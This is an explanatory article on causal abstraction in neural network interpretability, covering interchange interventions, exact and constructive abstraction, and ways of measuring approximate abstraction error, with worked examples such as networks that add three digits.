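# Causal abstraction: how faithful a simple causal model of a neural network must be, and how this is measured

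## Neural networks and algorithms as causal models

Causal abstraction is a method for testing whether a short, readable algorithm correctly describes what a neural network does internally. A researcher writes both the algorithm and the network as causal models, changes matching parts of each, and compares the results. If the two respond alike to every such change, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that it leaves out detail but gets the causes right. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the steps a trained network goes through between input and output. Trained networks rarely match a simple algorithm perfectly, so much of the research on causal abstraction deals with imperfect matches.

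### Complete knowledge that explains little

A neural network computes its output from a list of numbers, which can represent a sentence, a photograph or three digits. Each unit in the first layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products, and usually applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The result is the unit's activation. The first layer's activations are the input to the second layer, and so on until the last layer produces the output. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough. After that, the weights are fixed, and only the activations change from one input to the next.

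Anyone who has a network's weights can print every activation for any input and check every multiplication. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that, in this sense, people already have all the low-level causal facts about the network.

Those facts are of little help. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network consists of millions of weights. They write that even with all those weights, neither they nor anyone they know feels able to say how the network tells a cat from a dog. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, say that one could write out a language model as a single giant mathematical function, but that the result would be useless for explaining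 what the model does in a particular case. People who ask for an explanation usually have questions that walking through the arithmetic does not answer. A post from the Stanford AI Lab gives examples, such as whether a model treats all groups fairly and whether it is safe to deploy.

The difficulty arises even in tiny networks. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use a task in which the input is two pairs of shapes, and the right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm is to compare the shapes within each pair, then compare the two results. A network with a few dozen units can learn the task, but inspecting its weights doesn't reveal whether it follows that algorithm.

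It is also unknown whether every network has a short description. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that many do not. Three rules are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but nobody knows a compact set of rules for strong play at Go, and much of what a network learns in training is miscellaneous detail about the world that does not compress. If they are right, any algorithm short enough to read will leave out some of what a large network does. They allow that a lossy description could be good enough for some practical predictions. Their argument is weaker for narrow behaviours than for everything a network can do, but it is still a good reason to expect some mismatch between a network and a simple model of it.

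### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, and a rule for each variable that computes its value from other variables. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, use the term "structural equations" for the rules. An algorithm for adding three numbers makes a small example. It has three input variables a, b and c, one intermediate variable S, and an output, with two rules:

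- S = a + b
- output = S + c

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing its rule with a constant. Every other rule stays the same, and everything downstream is recomputed. For example, with inputs 1, 2 and 3, S is normally 3 and the output is 6. Setting S to 9 changes the output to 9 + 3 = 12, but a and b remain 1 and 2 because an intervention doesn't affect what comes before it.

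A simplified model is right or wrong about causes depending on whether it correctly predicts the effects of interventions. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives a medical example. Researchers once treated total cholesterol in the blood as a cause of heart disease, but raising it increased heart disease in some experiments and reduced it in others. The results conflicted because total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which on this account is protective, and a diet can raise the total by raising either one. Setting total cholesterol to a given level therefore has no definite effect on the heart, and no model with total cholesterol as its only causal variable can be correct. Other simplifications work very well. Temperature and pressure summarize the motions of some 10²² molecules in a litre of gas, and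 those two quantities alone are enough to predict what heating the gas will do.

A forward pass fits the definition of a causal model. The variables are the activations, and the rule for each is the weighted sum and simple function described above. The rules involve no randomness, and in an ordinary network no activation depends on itself, since each layer uses only earlier ones. Feeding the network an input counts as an intervention that sets the input variables. The network is the low-level model, and the proposed algorithm is the high-level model. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) explains that this shared format is useful because having a particular causal structure means satisfying a set of statements about what would happen under interventions. The claim that a network "first adds a and b" therefore becomes a list of predictions that an experimenter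 can check.

Checking a causal model is easier for a neural network than for the systems most sciences study, because one can record every activation, overwrite any of them with any value, and rerun the calculation with everything else unchanged. A neuroscientist can silence some cells with light or remove a gene, but cannot read out a whole brain, change one quantity in it, and run the same moment again. An economist has even less control. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) calls networks "completely closed and controlled systems", in which unobserved factors, the usual worry in causal research, are not a concern. It is still hard to find the right high-level variables and the places in the network that correspond to them.

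### Swapping a value between two inputs

Intervening to set S to 9 is trivial in the algorithm but hard to carry out in the network, because the network may represent 9 as a pattern across hundreds of activations, and nobody knows in advance what that pattern is.

The interchange intervention avoids this problem by using a pattern that the network itself produces. The experimenter picks a base input for the network to process and a source input to supply the replacement value. The experimenter runs the network on the source input and copies the activations at the chosen place, then runs it on the base input with the copied activations pasted in at the same place. The rest of the network computes its output from this mixture of activations. The experimenter makes the same swap in the algorithm and compares its output with the network's.

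Geiger, Lu and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds three digits. They hypothesize that it works like the algorithm above, first computing S = a + b and then adding c. The experimenter also needs an alignment, which pairs S with some part of the network, such as the first unit of the middle layer.

1. On the base input (1, 2, 3), the algorithm has S = 3 and gives 6.
2. On the source input (4, 5, 6), it has S = 9 and gives 15.
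3. With the source's S placed into the base run, it gives 9 + 3 = 12.
4. In the network, the experimenter copies the first middle unit's activation from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3).

If the hypothesis and the alignment are right, the network's output changes from 6 to 12.

Why go to this trouble, when the network already adds correctly? Because many different calculations give the same sums. Consider three small networks. One has a middle unit for a + b and another for c, and adds them. Another has a unit for a and a unit for b + c. The last comes from an appendix by Geiger, Lu and colleagues and has three middle units, holding a + b, a + b + c, and c, but its output simply copies the unit that already holds the full sum. All three are correct on every one of the 1,000 possible inputs, so no test that looks only at inputs and outputs can tell them apart. Swapping can:

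| Calculation | Part swapped | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm | S | 12 | 12 |
| Network that adds a and b first | unit for a + b | 12 | 12 |
| Network that adds b and c first | unit for b + c | 12 | 15 |
| Network that adds all three at once | unit for a + b | 6 | 6 |

The base input is (1, 2, 3) throughout. The network that starts by adding b and c passes the test with source (4, 5, 6), but only by coincidence. Its swapped unit contributes 5 + 6 = 11 and the base contributes 1, for a total of 12, which is also the algorithm's output. With source (4, 5, 9), the unit contributes 14, so the network outputs 15 while the algorithm still outputs 12. Swapping the unit for a instead gives 9, and swapping both units gives 18, so neither matches the algorithm.

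The network that adds all three at once fails for another reason. One of its units has an activation of exactly a + b, and a probe (a small model trained to read information out of activations) would find that sum without error. But nothing later in the network uses the unit, so replacing its value leaves the output at 6. Millière and Buckner compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond and decoding the word from the ripples. Someone with good enough equipment could do it, but that wouldn't show that the pond uses the word.

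The accidental pass also shows that a single swap is weak evidence. The network that first adds b and c agrees with the algorithm whenever a and c change by the same amount between base and source. With digits from 0 to 9, this happens in 67,000 of the million ordered pairs of inputs, or 6.7 per cent. The hypothesis about S holds exactly only if the outputs agree on all million pairs. The field's most common score, interchange intervention accuracy, is based on the share of swaps on which they agree.

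Other names for this operation include activation patching and causal tracing. In Millière and Buckner's example, the base input is "The capital of Germany is" and the source input is "The capital of France is". If replacing one component's activations on the base input with those from the source input changes the answer from Berlin to Paris, that component carries information the model uses to answer. Patching can show that a component matters without a detailed theory of what it does. For causal abstraction, researchers must also use the algorithm to predict the output after each swap beforehand.

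### Origins, and the problem of partial matches

The theory began outside AI. In 2017, Rubenstein and colleagues asked when two causal models of the same system, at different levels of detail, agree about the effects of interventions. Beckers and Halpern proposed a series of stricter definitions, because the earlier answer could relate models that they considered significantly different. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) applied interchange interventions to a trained language model, describing the method as "not yet formally grounded". Geiger, Lu and colleagues formally grounded it a year later, using Beckers and Halpern's definitions. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) credits later work by Wu and colleagues with making such experiments practical on large language models. The basic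 set-up has stayed the same, and *Parasite Features* (2026) still compares two causal models, a deep network and an algorithm that the network might implement.

In the 2020 experiment, Geiger, Richardson and Potts further trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. "Dance" implies "move", for example, but "not move" implies "not dance". Their proposed algorithm finds the relation between the two words that differ and reverses it if the sentence contains "not". BERT got 90 per cent of the held-out test sentences with "not" right, including those with word pairs it had not seen in negated sentences during that training. The researchers nevertheless regarded this as weak evidence of how BERT works internally, because nothing formally ties success on such a test to any particular internal structure, a problem that has occupied the field since.

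So they ran about seven million swaps at one location in the network, one for each ordered pair of their 2,678 examples. They then searched for groups of examples within which every swap produced the output the algorithm predicted. The largest had 98 members, and the next three had 63, 47 and 37. If swaps had a random effect on the output, the expected number of groups larger than 20 would be below one in a hundred million. The groups are a small part of the data, but the search was quick and could have missed larger ones. It also covered only one location, so the results don't set an upper limit on how well the algorithm fits BERT. They show that BERT matched the algorithm closely on some examples, but not how well it matches on the rest.

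Geiger, Lu and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they did not expect perfect correspondence on real problems, because training is approximate. Without an exact match, researchers have to decide how to measure the mismatch and how much mismatch is acceptable for a given use. Measuring it involves choosing which swaps to run and what to compare afterwards, then summarizing millions of results in a meaningful figure. An algorithm that is right about most swaps may be a good guide to where in a network to look next. But someone who wants to rely on it as proof that a network never takes an applicant's sex into account needs to know a good deal about the swaps where it was wrong.

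## When an algorithm is an exact abstraction of a network

In the adding example, only the outputs of the network and the algorithm had to agree. The formal definition of abstraction also requires them to agree on the algorithm's intermediate variables, for every intervention in a stated set. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues adapted the basic condition from Rubenstein and colleagues to apply it to neural networks.

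### Two routes to the same values

An algorithm is an exact abstraction of a network if two procedures give the same values for the algorithm's variables under every permitted intervention. The first is to intervene on the network, run it, and translate the resulting activations into the algorithm's terms. The second is to translate the intervention into the algorithm's terms, apply it to the algorithm, and run the algorithm. When the results always match, mathematicians say that the two procedures commute.

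Two functions do the translating. The state map, written τ (tau), takes a complete list of the network's activations and returns a value for every variable in the algorithm. The intervention map, written ω (omega), takes an intervention on the network and returns an intervention on the algorithm. Let L be the low-level model and H the high-level model, and let Solve(L, i) stand for the values that all of L's variables take after intervention i. The condition is then:

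τ(Solve(L, i)) = Solve(H, ω(i)) for every permitted intervention i

When this condition holds, the algorithm H is an exact transformation of the network L. For example, in the network that adds a and b first, τ sets S to the value of the unit for a + b, and ω maps "set that unit to 9" to "set S to 9". On the input (1, 2, 3), setting the unit to 9 and then applying τ gives S = 9 and an output of 12, which is also the result of setting S to 9 in the algorithm.

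The permitted interventions are those that ω translates, and they need not include everything an experimenter could do to the network. If ten units jointly store a number, overwriting three of them may correspond to nothing in the algorithm. But every intervention on the algorithm that the claim covers must be the translation of some permitted network intervention. Otherwise the algorithm would make predictions that no experiment on the network could check. If one network intervention includes another, its translation must also include the other's translation.

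Exact transformations can be chained. If a second model exactly describes the first, and a third exactly describes the second, then the third also exactly describes the first. A researcher can therefore simplify a network in small steps and check each step separately.

### Giving each variable its own part of the network

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) points out that exactness alone doesn't show where the network stores each of the algorithm's variables. Constructive abstraction requires these locations to be specified. It starts from an alignment, which divides the network's variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each of the algorithm's variables and one for everything unmapped. For each of the algorithm's variables, the alignment also includes a function that computes its value from the activations in its group.

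The alignment determines both translations, τ and ω. The map τ applies each group's function to that group's activations. The map ω uses the same functions to convert the new activations set by an intervention. It is defined only for interventions that set whole groups, so it excludes interventions on unmapped variables. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if the commuting condition holds for this τ and ω.

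*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) gives an example in which 99 people vote on a petition. The detailed model includes each person's yes or no vote, two advertisements that can influence the voters, and the total number of yes votes. The simpler model sorts the voters into three groups of 33, keeps only the number of yes votes in each group, and replaces the total with a variable for whether the petition passes, which requires more than 49 yes votes. Setting the first group's 33 votes so that 20 are yes in the detailed model corresponds to setting that group's count to 20 in the simpler one. There are more than 570 million ways to choose which 20 people vote yes, and the abstraction is exact only if they all have the same effect on the result, which they do because the result depends only on the total. If one person's vote counted twice, the same count could lead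 to different results and the abstraction would fail. Total cholesterol fails as a cause of heart disease for the same reason, since the same total can have different effects.

A description can also be exact without being constructive. Zaghw and colleagues take two binary variables, X1 and X2, and a high-level model that has a copy of each. They then redescribe the system with Y1, which is 1 if X1 and X2 differ and 0 if they match, and Y2, which equals X2. The new description loses no information, and it still agrees with the high-level model once the interventions are translated too. But working out X1 takes both Y1 and Y2, and working out X2 also takes Y2, so the two high-level variables cannot have separate groups of low-level variables. The intervention "set X1 to 0" also becomes "copy the current value of Y2 into Y1".

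Zaghw and colleagues prove that re-coding the values inside each group, or moving units to new positions, preserves every constructive abstraction built on those groups. Any other reversible re-coding breaks at least one. This matters for real networks, which Geiger and colleagues think typically spread their concepts over overlapping sets of units. Researchers therefore often look for better coordinates, such as rotated ones, before they assign groups.

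### Three simplifying operations

Any alignment amounts to three operations, which Geiger and colleagues apply in this order:

- Dropping variables removes the unmapped ones and links their causes directly to their effects. The technical name is marginalization.
- Merging variables turns each group into one variable, whose value is the full list of the group's values.
- Merging values treats different values of a variable as the same value.

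Their example is a small network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers, x1 and x2. Its three hidden units compute x1 − x2, x2 − x1 and x1 + x2, and replace any negative result with zero. The output is half the sum of the three units. For the input (5, 3), the units hold 2, 0 and 8, so the output is 5. The three operations shrink the network as follows:

| Stage | What lies between input and output | Rule for the output |
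|---|---|---|
| Original network | y1, y2, y3 | half of y1 + y2 + y3 |
| After dropping y3 | y1, y2 | half of y1 + y2 + x1 + x2 |
| After merging y1 and y2 | the pair (y1, y2) | half of y1 + y2 + x1 + x2 |
| After merging the pair's values | "is x1 at least x2?" | x1 if yes, x2 if no |

The final algorithm finds which number is larger and then outputs it, which is how most people would write it. As printed, the rule for merging the pair's values returns "yes" when y1 is at least zero, but y1 is never negative, so the rule always returns "yes". It should test whether y2 equals zero instead.

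Intervening on the hidden pair causes a more serious problem. The last step is exact if the only permitted interventions set the inputs, because the network and the algorithm both always output the larger number. But if the base input is (5, 3) and the source input is (1, 9), the intervention replaces the base's hidden pair with the source's, which is (0, 8). That pair translates to "no, x1 is not at least x2", so the algorithm outputs the base's x2, which is 3. The network outputs half of 0 + 8 + 5 + 3, which is 8 and matches neither of the base's numbers.

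*Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), the journal version of the same work, presents every step as a constructive abstraction of the one before. The last step isn't one, because a constructive abstraction has to hold under interventions on the pair. The output depends on the distance between the two numbers, which the yes-or-no variable discards. Merging the pair's values into the distance, y1 + y2, fixes this. The algorithm then adds the distance to the two inputs and halves the result, which matches the network under every intervention on the pair. So the network outputs the larger number without ever picking between the two.

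### A network that matches its algorithm

Constructive abstraction does hold for a small network that solves hierarchical equality, the task with two pairs of shapes. In the algorithm, Y1 is true if the first pair matches, Y2 is true if the second pair matches, and the output is true if Y1 and Y2 are equal. Geiger and colleagues chose the network's weights by hand so that it would follow this algorithm.

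Each shape is a triangle, a square or a pentagon, and two input units encode it as a pair of arbitrary numbers. The pentagon, for instance, is (0.012, −0.301). The first hidden layer has eight units. Four of them compare the numbers for the first pair of shapes, and their activations add up to the total difference p, which is zero only if the shapes match. The other four do the same for the second pair, giving q. The remaining layers compute |p − q| − (1 − ε)(p + q), where ε is a very small positive number. The result is zero if both pairs match, negative if neither does, and slightly above zero if exactly one does. A positive result therefore means "false", and anything else means "true".

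The alignment pairs each shape with its two input units, Y1 with the first four hidden units, Y2 with the other four, and the algorithm's output with the network's two output units. The eight units of the second hidden layer are unmapped. To decide which activations count as Y2 = true, the researchers run every input through both models and record which activations occur with each value of Y2. If two inputs produced the same activations in a group but different values of its variable, there would be no consistent translation from activations to values, and the abstraction would fail immediately.

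The following swap replaces Y2 in the base run with Y2 from the source run:

| Run | Algorithm | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Base: pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square | Y1 true, Y2 false, output false | p = 0, q = 1.617, output false |
| Source: square, pentagon, triangle, triangle | Y1 false, Y2 true, output false | p = 1.581, q = 0, output false |
| Base with Y2 from the source | Y1 true, Y2 true, output true | p = 0, q = 0, output true |

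Both inputs produce "false" on their own, but the swap produces "true" at both levels, so the network can't have passed the test just by repeating one of its original answers.

The full check covers all 3⁴ = 81 inputs that three shapes in four positions allow. Swapping Y1 or Y2 alone takes a base and a source, which gives (3⁴)² = 6,561 combinations. Swapping both variables, each from its own source, gives (3⁴)³ = 531,441. The network and the algorithm give the same output in every case. Geiger's notebook *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)* has code to build the network and evaluate the alignment.

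Every swap works because no unit in the first hidden layer mixes the two pairs. After the swap in the table, the layer has exactly the values it would have if the input were pentagon, pentagon, triangle, triangle. Every other swap also gives the layer values that some ordinary input produces, and the network gets all 81 ordinary inputs right. Networks that learn the task from examples have no such guarantee, because training doesn't require them to keep the pairs separate.

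### How coarse the algorithm can be

Most of the simplification comes from merging values, but a merge can hide a causal dependence. In a minimal example from Geiger and colleagues, X is 0 or 1, and Y equals X + 2. The alignment leaves Y unchanged but merges both values of X into a single value, "true". Setting X to 0 makes Y equal 2, and setting X to 1 makes Y equal 3, but both interventions translate to "set X to true", so the high-level model can't predict which value Y takes. Building a high-level model mechanically from this alignment gives the empty rule "Y equals Y", which allows both values of Y, while the original model allows only one for each setting of X.

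A model can also be too fine-grained. The standard example comes from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, and *Proportionality* (2021) retells it. A pigeon called Sophie, who has learned to peck only at red targets, sees a scarlet one and pecks. Yablo argues that it is better to say she pecked because the target was red than because it was scarlet, and even that the claim about scarlet is false. Scarlet is too specific, since Sophie would have pecked at any other shade of red. Geiger and colleagues are slightly more cautious, and call the claim about scarlet misleading, if not incorrect. They conclude that we should divide up a model's values so that its causes are proportional to their effects.

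The commuting condition enforces only half of this advice, because it rules out models that leave out too much but allows unnecessary detail. A model of Sophie that treats red and blue as the same colour fails because it can't predict when she pecks. A model with just "red" and "not red" passes, but so does one with a separate value for every shade. The researcher therefore has to choose a model that is proportional. In the network for the larger of two numbers, the distance between the inputs is the right level of detail. The original pair of activations has more detail than necessary, and the yes-or-no answer has too little.

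Two trivial descriptions of a network are always exact. One is the network itself, since any model is an abstraction of itself, but *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that such an interpretation is "not very useful". The other is a table of the network's inputs and outputs, which is exact because it does not describe the hidden units at all. An exact match is informative only if the algorithm has intermediate variables that could have failed the test and are simple enough to understand.

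Between those extremes, one system can have several exact descriptions. Geiger and colleagues show this with bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly going through it and swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. The full model records each comparison. A simpler one keeps only the state of the list after each pass, and the simplest keeps only the unsorted and sorted lists. Debugging the comparisons requires the full model, but the simplest is enough to check whether the list ends up sorted.

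### Why trained networks rarely qualify

How hard the condition is to meet depends on which interventions it covers. The strongest form covers every value that the units in a group could take. Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, consider this unrealistic to check for a deep network. The usual alternative, which Lorenz and Tull call interchange abstraction, covers only values that the network produces on actual inputs.

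The difference affects even the hand-built network. Suppose the first pair of shapes doesn't match, and an experimenter sets the second group of units to an extremely small difference that no two shapes produce. Neither difference is then zero, which would naturally mean "neither pair matches" and should give "true". But if q is small enough compared with ε, the formula comes out positive and the network outputs "false". The alignment avoids this contradiction by not translating such activations. The proof therefore covers only the values that the network's 81 inputs produce, and over those values the network matches the algorithm exactly.

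Even the weaker condition is demanding. As *Parasite Features* states it, the two outputs must agree for every pair of source and base inputs, so one pair on which they differ refutes the claim.

A network can fail in this way while performing its task perfectly. For example, a network that adds three digits might store a + b + 0.01c in the unit for a + b. A later layer subtracts the extra 0.01c, so every ordinary sum is correct. But if an experimenter copies the unit's value from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3), the copied value includes an extra 0.06, and the later layer subtracts only 0.03. The output is 12.03 instead of the algorithm's 12, so the match is not exact.

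Rounding the output to a whole number, another example of merging values, would restore exactness here, but only because the leak is small. If the unit picked up 0.1c instead, the rounded answer would be wrong whenever the third digits of the two inputs differed by six or more, which happens in a fifth of all swaps. Ordinary training doesn't discourage such leaks, because it rewards correct outputs on ordinary inputs, where the errors cancel.

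Someone who needs a guarantee may require an exact match, because its predictions have no exceptions within the stated set of interventions. For most research, though, the definition gives too little information. Geiger and colleagues describe exact transformation as "all-or-nothing". A network that deviates from the algorithm on one swap in 531,441 fails just as a network that deviates on half of them does, and it makes no difference whether the wrong answer was 12.03 or 300. They therefore also define a graded version, which measures how closely the network agrees with the algorithm instead of requiring perfect agreement.

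## Measuring how far an abstraction falls short

A graded measure compares the same two results as the exact definition. Instead of asking only whether they are identical, it records how far apart they are for each intervention and combines the differences into one number. Geiger and colleagues give a general formula:

score = S[ Sim( τ(Solve(L, i)), Solve(H, ω(i)) ) ], with i drawn from P

The formula leaves three choices to the researcher:

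- Sim is a function that compares the two results and returns a number.
- P is a probability distribution over interventions, which settles which ones count and how much weight each gets.
- S is a statistic, such as the average, that reduces all the comparisons to a single figure.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the special case in which Sim is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't, and S is the average. Geiger and colleagues call H an approximate abstraction if the score is above a chosen cutoff. That makes sense when Sim measures agreement, but when it measures distance, as in their example, lower scores are better, so the score must be below the cutoff.

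In that example, a detailed model adds any two whole numbers, and a simpler model adds only multiples of ten. The translation rounds every number down to a multiple of ten. (The printed formula takes the remainder after division by ten instead, but the errors are the same.) For 14 and 23, the detailed sum is 37, which rounds down to 30, and the simpler model also gives 10 + 20 = 30. For 17 and 25, the detailed sum is 42, which rounds down to 40, but the simpler model still gives 30. The simpler model is off by 10 whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, so the average error is 4.5.

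Other error measures and other inputs give different figures for the same two models. The worst error is 10, and the share of exact matches is 55 per cent. The average error rises to 10 if every number ends in 9, as prices often do, and falls to zero if no number ends in a digit above 4. An error of 4.5 is therefore almost useless for judging the simpler model unless the measure and the inputs are also given.

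### Comparing two outcomes

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, start with a distance between two states of a model, where a state is a complete list of its variables' values. For a model with five variables, one option is:

distance = √( w₁(x₁ − x₁′)² + … + w₅(x₅ − x₅′)² )

Each weight w reflects how much the researcher cares about its variable. If x₃ is gender, for example, a researcher with no interest in gender can set w₃ to zero. Beckers and colleagues leave the choice of weights open because it depends on the application. But if w₃ is zero, two states that differ only in gender are at distance zero, so an error of zero no longer proves that the abstraction is exact.

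When the models include randomness, researchers usually compare probability distributions instead of single states. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero if two distributions are identical and largest if they have no outcomes in common. They caution that two models can have the same distribution and still differ on individual cases. Suppose an algorithm outputs its input, which is 0 or 1, and a network outputs the opposite. If both inputs are equally common, each model outputs 1 half the time, so the distance is zero even though their outputs differ on every input. A neural network's calculation isn't random, so it can be compared with an algorithm input by input, which is safer.

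Comparing the diagrams of two causal models can miss differences in their effects. *A Ladder of Causal Distances* (Peyrard and West, 2020) gives the example of two models in which a drug's daily dose affects life expectancy. In one, a higher dose lengthens life, and in the other it shortens life by the same amount. Both diagrams have a single arrow from dose to life expectancy, so two standard measures that compare diagrams give a distance of zero, even though the models imply opposite policies.

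An error measure can compare results in the algorithm's terms or in the network's. The general formula uses the algorithm's terms, so detail that the translation discards doesn't count as error. In an example from Zennaro and colleagues, a simplified model of smoking and lung cancer has an error of about 0.385, while a model with one variable that has only one possible value has an error of zero, because it predicts nothing.

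Their alternative translates the algorithm's answer back into detailed terms, spreading the probability evenly over all the detailed states that the answer could stand for, and measures the distance there. They call this distance interventional information loss, and it is never smaller than the ordinary error. In a simulation, they selected one simplified health model by minimising the ordinary error and another by minimising information loss. The first was better at reproducing a coarse health index. With smoking switched on, it and the detailed model both gave a probability of 0.797, while the second gave 0.799 against the detailed model's 0.681. The second did better when they fed the simplified model's answer back into the detailed model to predict car accidents. The correct probability for smokers was 0.766, and the prediction was 0.341 using the first model and 0.680 using the second.

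### A bound on the worst case

Beckers and colleagues extend their distance between states to a distance between models by taking the largest difference that any permitted intervention produces on any input:

d(L, H) = max over i and u of distance( τ(L(u, i)), H(τ_U(u), ω(i)) )

Here u is the context, meaning everything determined outside the model, which for a neural network is its input. L(u, i) is the state that L reaches on input u after intervention i, and τ_U translates the network's inputs into the algorithm's. If d is at most α, then H is a τ-α approximate abstraction of L, and its predictions are never off by more than α. When α is zero, the abstraction is exact.

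The full definition uses whichever translation of inputs, τ_U, gives the smallest distance, because Beckers and colleagues think this translation plays only a minor role. For a neural network, this choice can understate the error, because the task normally fixes the translation. If the input is an image of a 3, the algorithm should receive a 3, even if another pairing would make the error smaller.

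They illustrate the definition with El Niño, a recurrent warming of the equatorial Pacific. The detailed model, adapted from a climate study by Chalupka and others, has wind speeds and sea surface temperatures at many points on a grid. The simple model has one variable for the type of wind pattern and one for the type of temperature pattern, and one of the temperature types corresponds to El Niño. For any wind pattern, a researcher can calculate the temperatures with the detailed model and then classify them, or classify the wind pattern and predict the temperature type with the simple model. The two answers sometimes differ, and the error α is the largest difference over all wind patterns and outside conditions.

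If some inputs are more common than others, Beckers and colleagues average the distance over inputs but still take the worst intervention. For people who can tolerate small errors but not large ones, they replace the average with the probability that the error is at least some size β.

### When one intervention in a hundred goes wrong

The algorithm that adds three digits, starting with a + b, shows how much these summaries can differ. Suppose a network also has a unit for a + b, but the next layer misreads it. Take three versions of the fault:

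- Network A reads 18 as 17 and every other value correctly.
- Network B reads 18 as 0 and every other value correctly.
- Network C reads every value as one less than it is.

The sum a + b is 18 only when both digits are 9, which is true of one source input in a hundred. Networks A and B therefore give the wrong output on 10,000 of the million possible swaps.

| Network | Share of swaps wrong | Average error | Worst error | Share wrong by 10 or more |
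|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.01 | 1 | 0% |
| B | 1% | 0.18 | 18 | 1% |
| C | 100% | 1 | 1 | 0% |

If the comparison records only whether the outputs match, the algorithm is right about Network A 99 per cent of the time and wrong about Network C every time, yet its worst-case error for both is 1, the highest possible value. The worst error in the table takes the size of mistakes into account, but it doesn't distinguish A from C either. The share of wrong swaps does, but it doesn't distinguish A from B, where the algorithm's mistakes are equally frequent but much larger.

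The errors in Networks A and B are also concentrated in source inputs that begin with two nines, where the algorithm is wrong on every swap. Errors scattered at random over all inputs could give the same 99 per cent, but they would matter less to someone who mostly works with numbers that begin with two nines.

### Worst case or average

The standard measure in one line of research is the worst-case error, which is the largest error over all permitted interventions. This research includes *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) and *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (2024), which applies abstraction to repeated choices between uncertain options. Zennaro and colleagues also use the worst case, because it is robust. The reasoning is that someone who relies on a simplified model may need its prediction for any permitted intervention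 and can't know in advance which, so a guarantee has to bound the largest error.

Beckers and colleagues, who also define a worst-case measure, challenge that premise because the purpose of an abstraction is often to leave out rare low-level cases. Someone could in principle set a room to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but nobody means that by setting the temperature, and a heater with a fan is very unlikely to do it. A strict worst-case measure would still judge the model of the room by that case. They instead average the error over the ways someone might carry out each high-level intervention, weighted by likelihood, and then take the high-level intervention with the largest average error.

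One can still use the worst case if strange cases are removed from the permitted set, but it is then hard to choose which interventions to permit. People know from experience which temperature patterns are absurd for heaters, but nobody has comparable experience with the activations of a neural network.

Averaging the error over interventions is justified if each intervention occurs with a known frequency and the harm from an error is proportional to its size. The total expected harm is then proportional to the average error multiplied by the number of uses. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, list several methods that average over interventions, including one by Kekić and others. Geiger and colleagues credit Rischel and Weichwald, among others, with putting probabilities on interventions. Peyrard and West also use an average, but allow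 extra weight for critical interventions. They note that two slightly wrong predictions may be preferable to one that is completely wrong.

Both premises are weaker for neural networks than for drugs or climate. Although inputs have frequencies in ordinary use, swaps don't, because no user pastes activations from one input into the run on another. Giving every swap equal weight is therefore a judgment about what matters rather than an estimate of how often each swap will happen. Harm also isn't always proportional to error. If one large error is much worse than many small ones, the probability of an error above β is more useful than the average error.

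An average also gives only a weak bound on individual errors. If an intervention has weight w, its error can be as large as the average divided by w. With a million equally weighted swaps, one swap can have an error of 10 even when the average error is 0.00001. Peyrard and West similarly prove that, without any intervention, the behaviour of two models with nine variables can differ by up to ten times the average distance between the models.

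The worst-case error is the right measure for a safety guarantee, which must cover every case. The average error is more useful for comparing candidate algorithms, because it can distinguish an algorithm that fails on 1 per cent of swaps from one that always fails.

### Which interventions count

Both summaries depend on which interventions are included. Zennaro and colleagues' most complete set contains every way of choosing one group of the simple model's variables to intervene on and a separate group to observe. Ten variables give 57,002 such pairs. Some pairs run against the direction of causation, such as changing people's health to see whether they smoke. Smaller sets keep only the pairs in which the intervention can affect the outcome, or only those in which it sets the outcome's direct causes.

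In another simulation, Zennaro and colleagues aimed to predict lung cancer after a change in people's environment, which had three possible settings. The simple model's probabilities were 0.445, 0.555 and 0.655. They selected one abstraction using the broad set of causal interventions and another using only direct causes. Predictions from the first were off by 0.22 to 0.28, compared with 0.12 to 0.18 for the second, because the broad set favoured a compromise between many interventions.

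A set of interventions can also be too narrow. Beckers and colleagues insist on including interventions that change several variables at once, because variables sometimes act together. Suppose a network outputs 1 if either of two units is on, and both are always on. Switching off one unit doesn't change the output, so an algorithm that always outputs 1 passes every single-unit test and fails only when both units are switched off. Zennaro and colleagues find no general way to work out the error of a combined intervention from the errors of its parts, so researchers have to test combinations directly.

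### Stacking approximate abstractions

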